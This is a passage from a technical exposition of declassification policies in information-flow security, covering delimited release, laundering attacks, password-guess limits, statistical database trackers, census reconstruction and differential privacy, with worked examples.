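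This shows only that the attacker can't always succeed. For a secret chosen uniformly from N values, the same counting also limits how often the attacker succeeds. A program that makes q tests finds the secret only if it is one of the q values the program tests while the answers are no, or the one value it guesses after the last no. Its chance of success is therefore at most (q + 1)/N. For a random 64-bit secret, a trillion tests give a chance of about one in 18 million.

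The result depends on several conditions:

- *The secret must be long.* A four-digit PIN has a fixed length, and a loop can try all 10,000 values in an instant. A statement about ever longer secrets gives it no protection.
- *The secret must be random for the probability bound to hold.* People choose passwords that are easier to guess than their length suggests.
- *The program must run one step at a time.* Volpano and Smith found programs that pass their type system but leak a secret in linear time when several threads run in lockstep.

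Li and Zdancewic add that relative secrecy covers only one kind of release, and that a policy such as "the parity may become public" would need a different framework. Sabelfeld and Sands classify relative secrecy as a "when" policy because it means, in effect, that the secret won't come out until a very long time has passed.

Volpano first proves the hashing result for an attacker who holds `f(h)`, where security depends on how hard `f` is to reverse. He then adapts the result to passwords that a system stores unhashed in a protected file. There the attacker gets `match` instead of `f(h)`, and security depends on how many guesses the attacker can make.

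### One guess per run

An escape hatch can be stricter than Li and Zdancewic's label, because it names a particular guess. Suppose the only hatch is `pwd = guess`, with `guess` public. The honest program passes:

`l := declassify(pwd = guess)`

The search loop does not:

`guess := 0; while not declassify(pwd = guess) do guess := guess + 1`

Two runs start with `guess` = 9, but the password is 3 in one and 5 in the other. The public variables start out equal, and the escape hatch is false in both runs because neither password is 9. Delimited release therefore requires equal public outputs, but `guess` ends as 3 in the first run and 5 in the second.

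A starting guess of 9 divides the possible passwords into two classes, {9} and everything else. One run may reveal only which class contains the password. The label `λx. λy. x = y` permits a comparison with every `y`, while the hatch permits a comparison only with the value that `guess` held at the start. An owner can allow three attempts in one run by declaring three hatches, `pwd = guess1`, `pwd = guess2` and `pwd = guess3`.

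But the definition covers only a single run, so an attacker can carry out the forbidden loop by hand, running the honest program with `guess` = 0, then with `guess` = 1, and so on. Every run satisfies delimited release. The first separates {0} from the rest, the second separates {1}, and after 9,999 runs each four-digit PIN is in its own class.

Whether delimited release forbids the search thus depends on what counts as the program. If the program is one login attempt, the definition permits the search. If the program is the cash machine's whole day of operation, with all the attempts in memory at the start, and the only escape hatch is for the first attempt, the definition forbids the second.

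### How much one guess reveals

A four-digit PIN shows why it is hard to say how serious one guess is. If all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, an attacker who tests one of them will be right with probability 0.0001.

Shannon entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For the PIN it is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. For a deterministic program whose only varying input is the secret, the amount leaked equals the entropy of the output, as lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) derive. The output here is a yes or a no:

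−0.0001 × log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 × log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0013 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0015 bits

This is an average. A yes reveals all 13.3 bits but happens once in 10,000 times, and a no reveals about 0.00014 bits.

A thief may care more about the chance of guessing the PIN in one try. Before the test, that chance is 1 in 10,000. According to lecture slides from Boston University, the chance afterwards is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times the chance that the best guess is right given that answer.

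0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × (1/9,999) = 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

So a test that leaks about a hundredth of one percent of the PIN's entropy doubles the thief's chance of guessing it, though only to 2 in 10,000. Measured by the logarithm of this improvement, the same test leaks a full bit. The two measures don't conflict, because entropy averages over everything the thief might still not know, while the other measure depends only on the thief's best guess.

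The comparison protects the PIN only briefly if an attacker can make unlimited guesses. Trying the PINs in order takes about 5,000 attempts on average, which is less than an hour and a half at one per second.

The first guess is far more useful to an attacker when some PINs are more common than others. If one customer in ten chose 1234, a single test of that PIN would succeed 10% of the time and leak about 0.47 bits, roughly 300 times as much as in the uniform case, even though the program and its escape hatch would be the same. A what-dimension policy specifies which question the attacker may ask, but the damage also depends on how people choose their secrets.

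### Limiting the number of uses

Each test is nearly harmless but thousands are not, so an obvious addition to the policy is to limit the number of tests. Russo and colleagues built such a limit into SecLib, a Haskell library for information-flow control. In SecLib, an escape hatch is a function that trusted code creates and passes to untrusted code. The function `ntimes` takes a number and a hatch, and returns a new hatch that works only that many times. The new hatch reduces a counter by one at each use and returns nothing once the counter reaches zero.

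Their example is a login program whose policy permits three equality tests:

`ntimes 3 (hatch (\(spwd,c) -> cypher spwd == c))`

The part after `hatch` compares the stored password with the string `c` that the user typed. The hatch limits the user to three attempts even if someone untrusted writes the login code. To show this, Russo and colleagues change the login code so that it no longer counts attempts. The changed program still passes Haskell's type checker, but it crashes when the user tries a fourth password, because the hatch returns nothing.

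Untrusted code could get around the counter by creating new hatches, each with a fresh counter, so it must not be able to import the module that creates them. The hatch should also accept only one fixed type of data, because a general one might accept a whole list of secrets and release them all in one use. A refusal is public, so it must not depend on a secret. SecLib's types ensure this by preventing a hatch from running inside a secret computation.

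Limiting how many times an escape hatch can be used doesn't replace choosing the right hatch. Three failed equality tests on a four-digit PIN leave 9,997 possibilities, but three less-than tests can cut the number to 1,250. A limit on logins also doesn't protect a system that publishes password hashes, because an attacker can test guesses on another computer.

SecLib's counter has the same gap as delimited release. The library's documentation, Hackage's *SecLib.Declassification*, states that the limit applies to a single run. The counter is in the program's memory, so restarting the login program gives the attacker three more tries. To stop a search across runs, the system has to store the count with the account and update it before releasing each answer.

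Even a stored count can be evaded if a correct login resets it to zero, because an attacker can make two attempts after each of the owner's logins and never reach the limit. The attacker would then find a random PIN after about 2,500 of the owner's logins on average. A limit per account also does little to stop a thief who has many accounts to try. With 10,000 stolen cards and three attempts on each, the thief can expect to guess three of the PINs.

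## What does permission to publish an average protect?

A company keeps the salaries of its `n` employees in secret variables, `h1` to `hn`, and is willing to publish their average. Sabelfeld and Myers use this as their first example of delimited release:

`avg := declassify((h1 + ... + hn)/n)`

The program violates noninterference, because a raise for anyone changes `avg`. It satisfies delimited release, because any two initial memories that give the hatch the same value produce the same `avg`. An observer who knows `n` can multiply it by the average to get the total. Three salaries that average $50,000 add up to $150,000. If each salary is a whole number of thousands, 11,476 different lists have that total, and the observer can't tell which one is real. Exchanging two people's salaries doesn't change the total, so the observer can't learn from the average which of them earns more.

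### Copying one salary into every variable

The laundering attack on this program targets one employee, number `i`:

```
h1 := hi; ... hn := hi;
avg := declassify((h1 + ... + hn)/n)
```

The average of `n` copies of a number is that number, so `avg` ends up equal to the target's salary. To show that this violates delimited release, Sabelfeld and Myers take `i` = 1 and two memories in which the first two salaries are swapped. Every other variable is 0.

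| | First memory | Second memory |
|---|---|---|
| `h1` at the start | 2 | 3 |
| `h2` at the start | 3 | 2 |
| Hatch at the start | 5/n | 5/n |
| `avg` after the honest program | 5/n | 5/n |
| `avg` after the attack | 2 | 3 |

The hatch has the same value in both memories, so `avg` should too. The same two memories show that a variant that sets everyone else's salary to 0 before averaging is also insecure, since `avg` is then 2/n in one run and 3/n in the other. The type system rejects both attacks because they update variables that appear in a later hatch.

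In relaxed noninterference, the permission to publish an average is an entry in the global list of policies. For three salaries, the entry is

`(σ1 + σ2 + σ3)/3`

and a safe program must equal some secret-free f applied to that one value. The copying attack computes `(σ1 + σ1 + σ1)/3` instead. The integrity labels show at the first addition that the program is adding σ1 again instead of σ2, so the result stays secret.

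The two definitions treat some harmless programs differently. Delimited release accepts a program that adds the salaries in any order. Under the published rules of relaxed noninterference, `(σ3 + σ2 + σ1)/3` matches the policy only if someone adds a rule that the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. Rounding also affects what a permission covers. If division drops the remainder, totals of 150, 151 and 152 all give an average of 50, so permission to publish the average doesn't cover the total, although permission to publish the total still covers the average. The examples below use exact division.

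### What the observer already knows

Li and Zdancewic acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't verify anything about the policies themselves. They recommend studying a policy's effects separately, which is less work than studying the whole program. The effects of a policy that releases an average depend heavily on what the audience knows.

Suppose the three salaries are 40, 50 and 60, and the program publishes only their average, 50. A colleague who knows that two of the salaries are 40 and 50 can compute 150 − 40 − 50 and learn that the third is 60. Someone who knows only that two of the salaries are between 40 and 50 still learns that the third is between 50 and 70.

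Delimited release does not account for this knowledge unless the policy's author includes it in the policy. One way is to declare `h1` and `h2` low, since this colleague already knows them. The definition then compares only memories with the same `h1`, `h2` and average, which must also have the same `h3`, so a program that publishes `h3` directly would pass. For this audience, permission to publish the average is permission to publish the third salary. Similarly, in a company of two, each employee can work out the other's salary from the average.

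### Two averages and a subtraction

An observer with no inside knowledge can get the same result from two permitted averages:

```
l1 := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3)/3);
l2 := declassify((h1 + h2)/2);
l3 := h3
```

With salaries of 40, 50 and 60, `l1` is 50 and `l2` is 45. Subtracting one total from the other, 3 × 50 − 2 × 45, gives the third salary, 60. This is called differencing. Delimited release accepts the whole program, including the last line, because all the hatches apply together and two memories that agree on both averages also agree on `h3`. The type system rejects `l3 := h3` but accepts `l3 := 3*l1 − 2*l2`, which uses only public variables. Relaxed noninterference also accepts the second version, since f can do the subtraction.

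Differencing can also happen by accident. Suppose a company publishes its average salary every month and hires one person in March. If no other salary changes, the February and March averages together reveal the new employee's pay, even though each month's run satisfies delimited release on its own.

For sums and averages, linear algebra can detect the problem in advance. If salaries can be any numbers, a list of sums reveals `h1` exactly when some weighted combination of the sums leaves `h1` alone. Three sums over pairs are enough:

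((h1 + h2) + (h1 + h3) − (h2 + h3)) / 2 = h1

Four people arranged in a ring are safer. If the company publishes `h1 + h2`, `h2 + h3`, `h3 + h4` and `h4 + h1`, the first and third salaries could rise by any amount and the other two fall by the same amount without changing any published sum. A reviewer can test a list of hatches this way, but neither definition requires it.

### Refusing small groups

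A database that answers statistical questions can refuse to give totals for small groups. It must also refuse to give totals for groups that include almost everyone, because subtracting such a total from the overall total gives the total for the few people left out. Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in 1979 how to get around both limits with a query they called a tracker.

Take a company of 20 people whose database answers only for groups of 4 to 16. One employee is a lawyer, and half the staff work in Leeds. The attacker asks for four payroll totals:

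| Group | Size | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Works in Leeds | 10 | 500 |
| Works elsewhere | 10 | 520 |
| Is a lawyer or works in Leeds | 10 | 500 |
| Is a lawyer or works elsewhere | 11 | 580 |

The first two groups cover everyone once and add up to 1,020. The last two also cover everyone but count the lawyer twice, and they add up to 1,080. The lawyer therefore earns the difference, 60. "Works in Leeds" is the tracker, and the attacker can reuse it against anyone a query can single out.

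Giving inexact answers is another defence, and Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed its limits in 2003. In their model, each of `n` people has one secret bit, such as whether they earn more than 100. The attacker may ask how many people in any group have a bit of 1, and every answer is off by at most `E`.

Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group and then finds any list of bits that fits all the answers to within E. Consider the group of people who have a 1 in the real data but a 0 in the attacker's list. The two lists' counts for this group differ by the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to people with a 0 in the real data and a 1 in the attacker's list. The attacker is therefore wrong about at most 4E people, which is 40 out of 1,000 if the errors are at most 10.

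Asking about every group would take 2^n questions. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker can recover almost all the bits with a feasible number of questions and amount of computation. A database that answers that many questions needs larger errors to prevent this.

### Reconstructing the 2010 US census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census about 308.7 million people, or nearly 500 per person. Many described a single census block, the smallest geographic unit, which can have one resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct individual records from the published tables. Several of them worked at the Bureau, and they describe the result as the first demonstration by a national statistical agency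 that the reconstruction Dinur and Nissim predicted is feasible at scale. The latest figures are from the version they published in 2025.

The simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows a single resident, who is White, another shows that the White resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that the resident isn't Hispanic. Together, the tables form a record that no single table contains. For larger blocks, Abowd and colleagues wrote each published count as a linear equation in the unknown records and had a computer find whole-number solutions. They used 34 sets of tables to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

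The dispute over this work began with an earlier estimate. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) reports that Census Bureau researchers claimed an attacker could reidentify 179 million people, about 58% of the population. Muralidhar objected that practically infinitely many reconstructions fit the published tables, so a match based on one of them proves little.

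Abowd and colleagues answer this by calculating how much any two reconstructions of a block can differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they can't differ at all if ages over 21 are grouped into ranges. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ from the confidential ones, and only in race or ethnicity. The calculation uses only public data, so an attacker can tell which blocks have only one possible reconstruction. Leaving out two sets of tables lowers the 97 million to 82.9 million. If each published count is an escape hatch, the hatches together determine those 97 million records, so delimited release would accept a program that printed them.

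A reconstructed record has no name attached. It may also be inaccurate, because the Bureau had swapped the locations of some households before it made the tables. To test whether an attacker could learn something about a named person, Abowd and colleagues matched the records by block, sex and age to two lists of names. They bought one list from commercial data companies and took the other from the census itself, to represent an attacker with very good information. They then checked the race and ethnicity in each matched record against the person's real census response:

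| Method | Correct, commercial list | Correct, census list |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 68.5 million (41.2%) | 208.5 million (77.9%) |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 76.3 million (45.9%) | 205.1 million (76.6%) |

(The percentages are shares of the matches attempted.)

Guessing does about as well as the attack, as other critics had argued. Ruggles and Van Riper, in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, calculated that assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, got comparable results from a method he called a "simple inference non-attack" because it makes only the kind of inference census data are meant to support.

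Abowd and colleagues accept the comparison for the national totals but argue that it misses the people at risk. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents were White alone in the 2020 census, so anyone can infer that a particular resident is probably White, even if that resident never filled in the form. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a confidentiality violation only if it depends on the person's own response. They therefore looked at people who were alone in their sex and age group on a fully reconstructed block and whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common answer there. Guessing the most common answer is always wrong for these 3.4 million people, about 1% of the population, but the attack was right 95% of the time.

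This answers Muralidhar's objection for the blocks with a single solution. The critics are still right that the totals in the tens or hundreds of millions are weak evidence of harm. The smaller figure is better evidence, but it concerns only race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues suggest that household tables could also reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they didn't attempt that reconstruction.

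### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. In the short definition by Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, the probabilities of the possible outputs barely change when one record is added or removed. Formally, a randomised procedure A satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of outputs,

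Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

Including your record can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.72 times as likely when ε = 1.

A company can publish a total under this rule by capping each salary at 200 and adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero. The noise needs an average size of 200/ε because one person can change the total by up to 200.

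Suppose the colleague who knows the salaries of 40 and 50 thinks the third is equally likely to be 60 or 100. With ε = 1, the published total can change the odds between them by a factor of at most e^(40/200), or 1.22, so the colleague can end up at most 55% confident in either. But the noise averages 200, more than the real total of 150, so the result is useless. In a company of 10,000 people, the same noise would shift the average salary by only about $20.

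The values of ε add up over releases, so two releases with ε = 1 together satisfy the definition with ε = 2. An attacker using differencing could request noisy totals with and without one person 10,000 times each and average the differences. The remaining error would typically be about 4, small enough to estimate the person's salary. The combined bound for those 20,000 releases is e^20,000, which is too large to give meaningful protection. The company therefore has to cap the total ε and stop answering when it reaches the cap. A list of hatches has no such running total, though one can add a counter, as SecLib does for password guesses.

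Delimited release suits programs that must give exact answers, such as an invoice or a bank balance, and it covers everything a program makes public. A proof that a noise formula is differentially private doesn't show that the program containing it never writes the raw salaries to a log, so the program needs a separate check. Delimited release can also protect facts about a group. A company that wants to hide its total payroll can leave out the escape hatch for it, whereas differential privacy allows a large company's payroll to be revealed almost exactly. Differential privacy adds a limit on the harm to each person that holds regardless of what the audience already knows.

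### Using both

A simple way to combine them is to put the noise inside the hatch. Let `r` be a secret variable that holds the noise:

`l := declassify(h1 + h2 + h3 + r)`

Delimited release now rejects a program that publishes the exact total. A total of 150 with `r` = 5 and a total of 151 with `r` = 4 both give the hatch the value 155, but the program would produce different outputs. A program that passes can reveal information about the salaries only through the noisy total, apart from leaks through termination or timing. If trusted code draws `r` independently from the right distribution, the public output is differentially private, because further calculation on a differentially private result can't weaken its privacy bound. Delimited release can't check how the code draws `r`.

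Statistical agencies face a related problem when the law requires some exact figures. The US Constitution requires exact state population counts, which the original definition of differential privacy doesn't allow. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, call such figures invariants. They compare only data sets that agree on the invariants, much as delimited release compares only memories that agree on the hatches. They call each group of data sets with the same invariants a universe, and they require the bound to hold in every universe.

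They use this to describe the Bureau's 2020 census system, which added noise to all the statistics and then removed it from the invariants. They also prove that a form of record swapping, similar to the 2010 method, satisfies differential privacy subject to its own invariants. Swapping appears to need a smaller ε than the 2020 system, but it leaves many more figures exact, so comparing the two values of ε is misleading. Exact figures can also still reveal individual values. If the total of three salaries is an invariant, a colleague who knows two of them learns the third, because only one data set in that universe fits what the colleague knows.

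The United States has since moved back towards exact statistics. On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered a ban on "noise infusion" in Census Bureau products, effective immediately and without public comment, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban includes record swapping and synthetic data and responds to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau may still coarsen data, for example by grouping ages, or withhold some figures as a last resort.

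A coarsened table, like an escape hatch, is an exact function of the records, so the Bureau again has to consider what its tables reveal together. Withholding a figure doesn't help if readers can subtract the others from a published total. Abowd and colleagues had compared the 2020 system with suppression and stronger swapping, and concluded that the alternatives either failed to protect confidentiality or made the data too poor for drawing voting districts. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues that banning noise doesn't remove the trade-off between confidentiality and accuracy. The Bureau expects that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and groups. It plans to release a trial data product for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

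## What do escape hatches leave unsaid about place, ownership and conditions?

A list of escape hatches specifies which facts a program may publish, but not when during the run it may publish them, whose consent it needs or what has to happen beforehand. Later definitions add these restrictions while keeping the idea of a permitted expression. Most of them start from weaknesses found by testing delimited release and relaxed noninterference against a few general principles.

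### Four sanity checks

Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for testing a definition of declassification, some of which have already come up:

- *Semantic consistency*: replacing a part of a program that contains no declassification with an equivalent part doesn't change whether the program is secure.
- *Conservativity*: a program without declassification is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference.
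- *Monotonicity of release*: adding a declassification never makes a secure program insecure.
- *Non-occlusion*: a declassification can't hide some other leak.

| | Semantic consistency | Conservativity | Monotonicity | Non-occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimited release | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Relaxed noninterference | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Naive release" | yes | yes | yes | no |

Delimited release fails non-occlusion because even an unreachable hatch counts, as the `h*h` example showed. It also accepts this program:

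`l := 0; (if l then l := declassify(h) else skip); l := h`

Zero counts as false, so the program always skips the declassification and then publishes the whole secret with an ordinary assignment.

Relaxed noninterference fails semantic consistency, as the example of `x % 2` and `(x % 4) % 2` showed. Askarov and Sabelfeld point out that even renaming a function can change whether a program counts as secure. If the label on `secret` permits only `hash(secret)`, the program `output := digest(secret)` counts as insecure even when `digest` is the same routine under another name. This sensitivity to syntax errs on the side of secrecy, and Mantel and Reinhard see some benefit in it, because a release can happen only where the program contains a particular expression.

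Sabelfeld and Sands made up a deliberately poor definition called "naive release". It accepts a program if any two runs either look the same to the observer or include at least one that executes a `declassify`, so a program could declassify 0 and then publish every secret it holds. Delimited release rejects that program, yet the two definitions have identical rows in the table. The principles can expose a weakness, but they don't measure how bad it is. Sabelfeld and Sands don't require every definition to satisfy all four principles, and treat a failure as a warning worth investigating.

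### Opening a hatch when the run reaches it

Askarov and Sabelfeld repair the occlusion problem with localized delimited release, in which a hatch stays closed until the run executes its `declassify`. Start two runs from memories M₁ and M₂ that agree on the low variables. Each run carries a set of the expressions it has declassified so far, E₁ for one run and E₂ for the other, and both sets start empty. Write M₁ I(E) M₂ if every expression in E has the same value in the two starting memories. The program is secure if one can match the runs step by step so that, at every matched point:

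1. M₁ I(E₁) M₂ if and only if M₁ I(E₂) M₂;
2. if M₁ I(E₁) M₂, the current memories agree on all low variables.

One step of a run may match several steps of the other, or none. As before, the definition ignores runs that never finish.

Condition 2 requires that the observer see no difference between the runs until the runs have declassified something that distinguishes M₁ from M₂. After that, the observer is allowed to tell them apart and the comparison stops. Condition 1 requires both runs to reach that point together, so that the act of declassifying doesn't reveal a secret.

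If the program above is run with `h` = 2 and again with `h` = 3, neither run declassifies anything, so both sets are still empty at the end and condition 2 still applies. But `l` is 2 in one run and 3 in the other, so the definition rejects the program. It also rejects `l := h; l := declassify(h)`, at the first assignment, but accepts the same two assignments in the opposite order.

Since it compares memories throughout the run, localized delimited release rejects even `l := h; l := 0`, which satisfies the version of noninterference that looks only at final values. That strictness makes sense if someone might see `l` halfway through. On the other hand, a hatch stays open once the run has reached it:

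`t := h; h := 0; l := declassify(h); h := t; l := h`

The `declassify` publishes 0, and the program reveals the secret two steps later. Askarov and Sabelfeld accept this program because the hatch `h` refers to the starting value of `h`, which the program may use freely after the `declassify`. They had also proposed a definition called gradual release, which rejects the program because it lets the observer learn something only at the moment of a declassification.

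The repair costs monotonicity. Let `t` be a high variable in

`t := 0; if h then l := t else l := 0`

which always sets `l` to 0 and is secure. Now mark the harmless release by writing `l := declassify(t)` in the first branch. Start one run with `h` = 1 and `t` = 0, and the other with `h` = 0 and `t` = 1. Only the run with `h` = 1 declassifies `t`, and the starting values of `t` differ, so condition 1 fails. The definition judges the release by what `t` held at the start, although `t` is 0 by the time it comes out.

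Every program that satisfies localized delimited release also satisfies delimited release. To enforce the stricter property, Askarov and Sabelfeld only had to modify Sabelfeld and Myers's type system to ban `declassify` inside a branch on a secret. The original system already tracked the order of updates and releases.

Graeme Smith's qualified release relaxes a different restriction, that a hatch refers only to initial values. Suppose a company gives each employee a secret bonus of up to 10% and then publishes the new average salary. Delimited release rejects this program because its hatch refers to the old salaries. Qualified release evaluates the hatch at the moment of release and adds a predicate that limits the result based on the initial values. If the salaries start at 40, 50 and 60, the published average must lie between 50 and 55. An attack that copies the salary of 60 into every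 variable would publish 60, which violates the predicate.

A range still allows other leaks. A program could pay everyone the full bonus if the salary `h1` is odd and nothing if it is even. The average would always be in range, but it would depend on the parity of `h1`. Smith checks the predicates with Dafny, a program verifier, because a type system cannot track everything they require.

In a distributed system, place can also mean a boundary between machines. In *A Cut Principle for Information Flow*, Guttman and Rowe (2015) consider a set of channels that every route from the secret to the observer must cross. They prove that if the traffic on those channels reveals no more than a stated limit, nothing downstream can reveal more. For example, if a polling station sends out only its totals, no later processing of those totals can reveal more about individual ballots than the totals do.

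### Hatches in concurrent programs

Comparing runs at the start and end isn't enough when several threads share memory, since another thread can change a variable between any two steps. Mantel and Reinhard therefore check every step separately. They take any two memories that match, let the same thread take one step in each, and require the results to match again. The check covers all matching memories, not just those that the thread would produce by itself. Their conditions differ in what counts as a match:

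- WHAT₁ requires the memories to agree on the low variables and on every hatch.
- WHAT₂ lets one choose a subset of the hatches and then applies WHAT₁ with that subset alone.
- WHERE requires agreement only on the low variables, but lets a step marked as a declassification break the match if the policy allows information to pass between the levels involved.

Let `h1 + h2` be the only hatch. The two WHAT conditions then give these results:

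| Program | WHAT₁ | WHAT₂ |
|---|---|---|
| `l := h1 + h2` | accepts | accepts |
| `h1 := 0` | rejects | accepts |
| `h1 := 0; l := h1 + h2` | rejects | rejects |

The middle program publishes nothing. WHAT₁ rejects it because the assignment can make the hatch's value differ between two memories where it was the same. For example, if `h1` and `h2` are 1 and 4 in one memory and 2 and 3 in the other, both sums are 5 before the assignment but 4 and 3 after it. WHAT₂ accepts the program because one may choose the empty subset, and then the sums no longer matter.

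WHAT₁ is compositional, meaning secure parts make a secure whole, so a programmer can check each thread separately. But it isn't monotonic, because `h1 := 0` is secure with no hatches and insecure once the policy includes one that the program never uses. WHAT₂ is monotonic but not compositional. It accepts each of the first two programs in the table, but running them in sequence leaks `h2`.

Mantel and Reinhard argue that a what-condition can't easily be both compositional and monotonic. It has to accept `l := h1 + h2`, which the hatch is meant to allow, but reject `h1 := 0; l := h1 + h2`. If it accepts `h1 := 0` on its own, it isn't compositional. Rejecting `h1 := 0` makes it non-monotonic unless it also rejects that program when there are no hatches, which would rule out practically every assignment.

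One can impose WHERE and a WHAT condition on the same program. In Mantel and Reinhard's example, a filter scans incoming mail for malware. The levels force all mail to pass through the filter before it gets to the reader, and the hatches let the public learn only whether each message is clean. Imposing both isn't the same as linking them, however. Askarov and Sabelfeld describe a company that publishes its average salary and later, after going bankrupt, has to disclose every salary. An attacker changes the program so that it:

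1. saves copies of the salaries;
2. overwrites them all with `h1`;
3. declassifies the "average", which is now `h1`;
4. restores the salaries and continues as before.

Both WHAT conditions accept this because the policy eventually allows every salary to be released. WHERE accepts it because each release happens at a marked step. Localized delimited release rejects it, since only the hatch for the average is open at step 3.

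### Data with several owners

So far one policy has covered all the secrets. But a web page that combines services from different companies handles data whose owners don't trust each other. *Decentralized Delimited Release*, by Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld, therefore lets each owner declare a separate set of escape hatches and allows a release only if every owner's policy permits it.

Suppose owners A and B both want `x` and `y` kept secret, and `z` is public. A lists `x + y` as an escape hatch, while B lists `x` and `y` as two separate hatches.

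| Program | A's policy | B's policy | Agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `z := x + y` | permits | permits | yes |
| `z := x` | forbids | permits | no |
| `x := y; z := x + y` | forbids | permits | no |

The owners wrote different hatches, but both policies permit releasing the sum. The last program is a laundering attack. If `x` and `y` both start as 1 in one memory and start as 0 and 2 in the other, A's hatch evaluates to 2 in both memories, but `z` ends as 2 in the first and 4 in the second.

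Each owner has a relation that pairs the starting memories an observer shouldn't be able to tell apart, and the owner's hatches remove some of these pairs. The definition takes the union of all owners' remaining pairs and requires the program to give indistinguishable results from the two memories in each pair. Any owner can therefore block a release. With a single owner, this is ordinary delimited release.

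Magazinius and colleagues enforce the policy in a small subset of JavaScript by inserting checks into each script before it runs. Their prototype used a feature of the Opera browser that let privileged code rewrite a script before the browser parsed it. Like the value-comparing monitor described earlier, the rewritten script keeps each variable's initial value and tracks the level of the conditions it is currently inside. It also stores each variable's current security level and a table of the declared hatches. Before an assignment such as `x = y + z`, it does the following:

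1. It checks that the current conditions aren't more secret than `x`.
2. It looks up `y + z` in the table of hatches.
3. If the expression is there, it checks that `y + z` still has its initial value, and then gives `x` the level that the hatch allows.
4. If the expression isn't there, it gives `x` a level at least as high as those of `y` and `z`.

If a check fails, the script enters an endless loop, which prevents the leak but also stops the page. In one test, two social networks agree to merge a user's contact lists, `a` and `b`. A malicious script that first copies another secret into `b` loops forever at the merge because `b` has changed.

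The monitor is stricter than the definition. If A is willing to release its variable `x` and B is willing to release its variable `y`, the definition permits `z := x + y`. The monitor doesn't, because it requires the exact expression `x + y` to be in both owners' lists. Magazinius and colleagues tried only two short scenarios, and their language subset leaves out objects. They cite an earlier inlined monitor, without declassification, whose overhead was 2 to 10 times the original running time.

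### Releases that depend on earlier events

A conditional hatch can't respond to a payment that arrives during the run. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, write policies that can. Each one has the form

flow pre P & φ mod x

where P is a condition that must hold at the moment of release, φ lists the expressions whose values may come out, and x is the public variable that receives them. The notation A(e) in φ means that two runs agree on the value of `e`, as they would for an escape hatch.

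Their main example is a clinic that sends a patient's diagnosis to an insurer but keeps the doctor's notes private. Here φ is A(`pr.diag`), the diagnosis in the patient record `pr`. The condition P requires all of the following:

- the record is the latest version, and the doctor has committed to it;
- the bookkeeper and the insurer's representative have both logged in with the right roles;
- the audit log already contains an entry for this release.

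The program writes the log entry a few lines before the release, so a hatch that depends only on the starting memory couldn't express this condition.

Under the security property, conditioned gradual release, an observer's knowledge of the initial secrets may grow only at a declassification where P holds, and by no more than the current values of the expressions in φ would reveal. To check a program, a type checker covers everything except the declassifications. A program verifier then shows that P always holds when the run reaches a declassification, and a comparison of two runs shows that the declassifying assignment reveals only what φ lists. If a programmer deleted the line that writes the log entry, the verifier could no longer establish P.

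Using current values makes laundering possible again, since a program can assign `h1` to `h0` and then release `h0`. Banerjee and colleagues prevent this by forbidding assignments to any secret variable that a policy mentions. They admit that this is impractical for programs like the electronic wallet, whose balance changes with every purchase. They suggest that policies refer to the value at the start of a session, but leave the details to future work.

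The property itself also has a gap. It allows a declassification inside a branch on a secret to reveal which branch the run took, even when φ doesn't mention that secret. For example, `if h ≥ k then declassify l := l + k` would satisfy a policy that releases nothing about `h`. The type checker closes the gap by banning declassification in such branches, as Askarov and Sabelfeld's type checker does.

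### One secret or the other, but not both

Some owners would release either of two secrets but never both. Sabelfeld and Sands mention a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. Neither the pad nor the encrypted text alone reveals anything about the message, but anyone who has both can read it. Hunt and Sands (2021), in *A Quantale of Information*, give the example of a law firm that represents both sides of a dispute. A lawyer may join either team but must not see both clients' files.

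Delimited release can't express a policy that lets a program publish either `h1` or `h2` but not both. A partition fine enough to let one program publish `h1` and another publish `h2` also lets a third publish both.

Another approach is a rule about commands that lets a program declassify `h1` only if it hasn't declassified `h2`, and vice versa. Sabelfeld and Sands show that such a rule can break monotonicity. A program that releases `h1` violates the rule if it also contains a `declassify` for `h2`, even one that reveals nothing about `h2`. Removing that harmless annotation makes the program secure.

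Hunt and Sands instead define the policy by what the observer learns. Take the program

`if l then l := h1 else l := h2`

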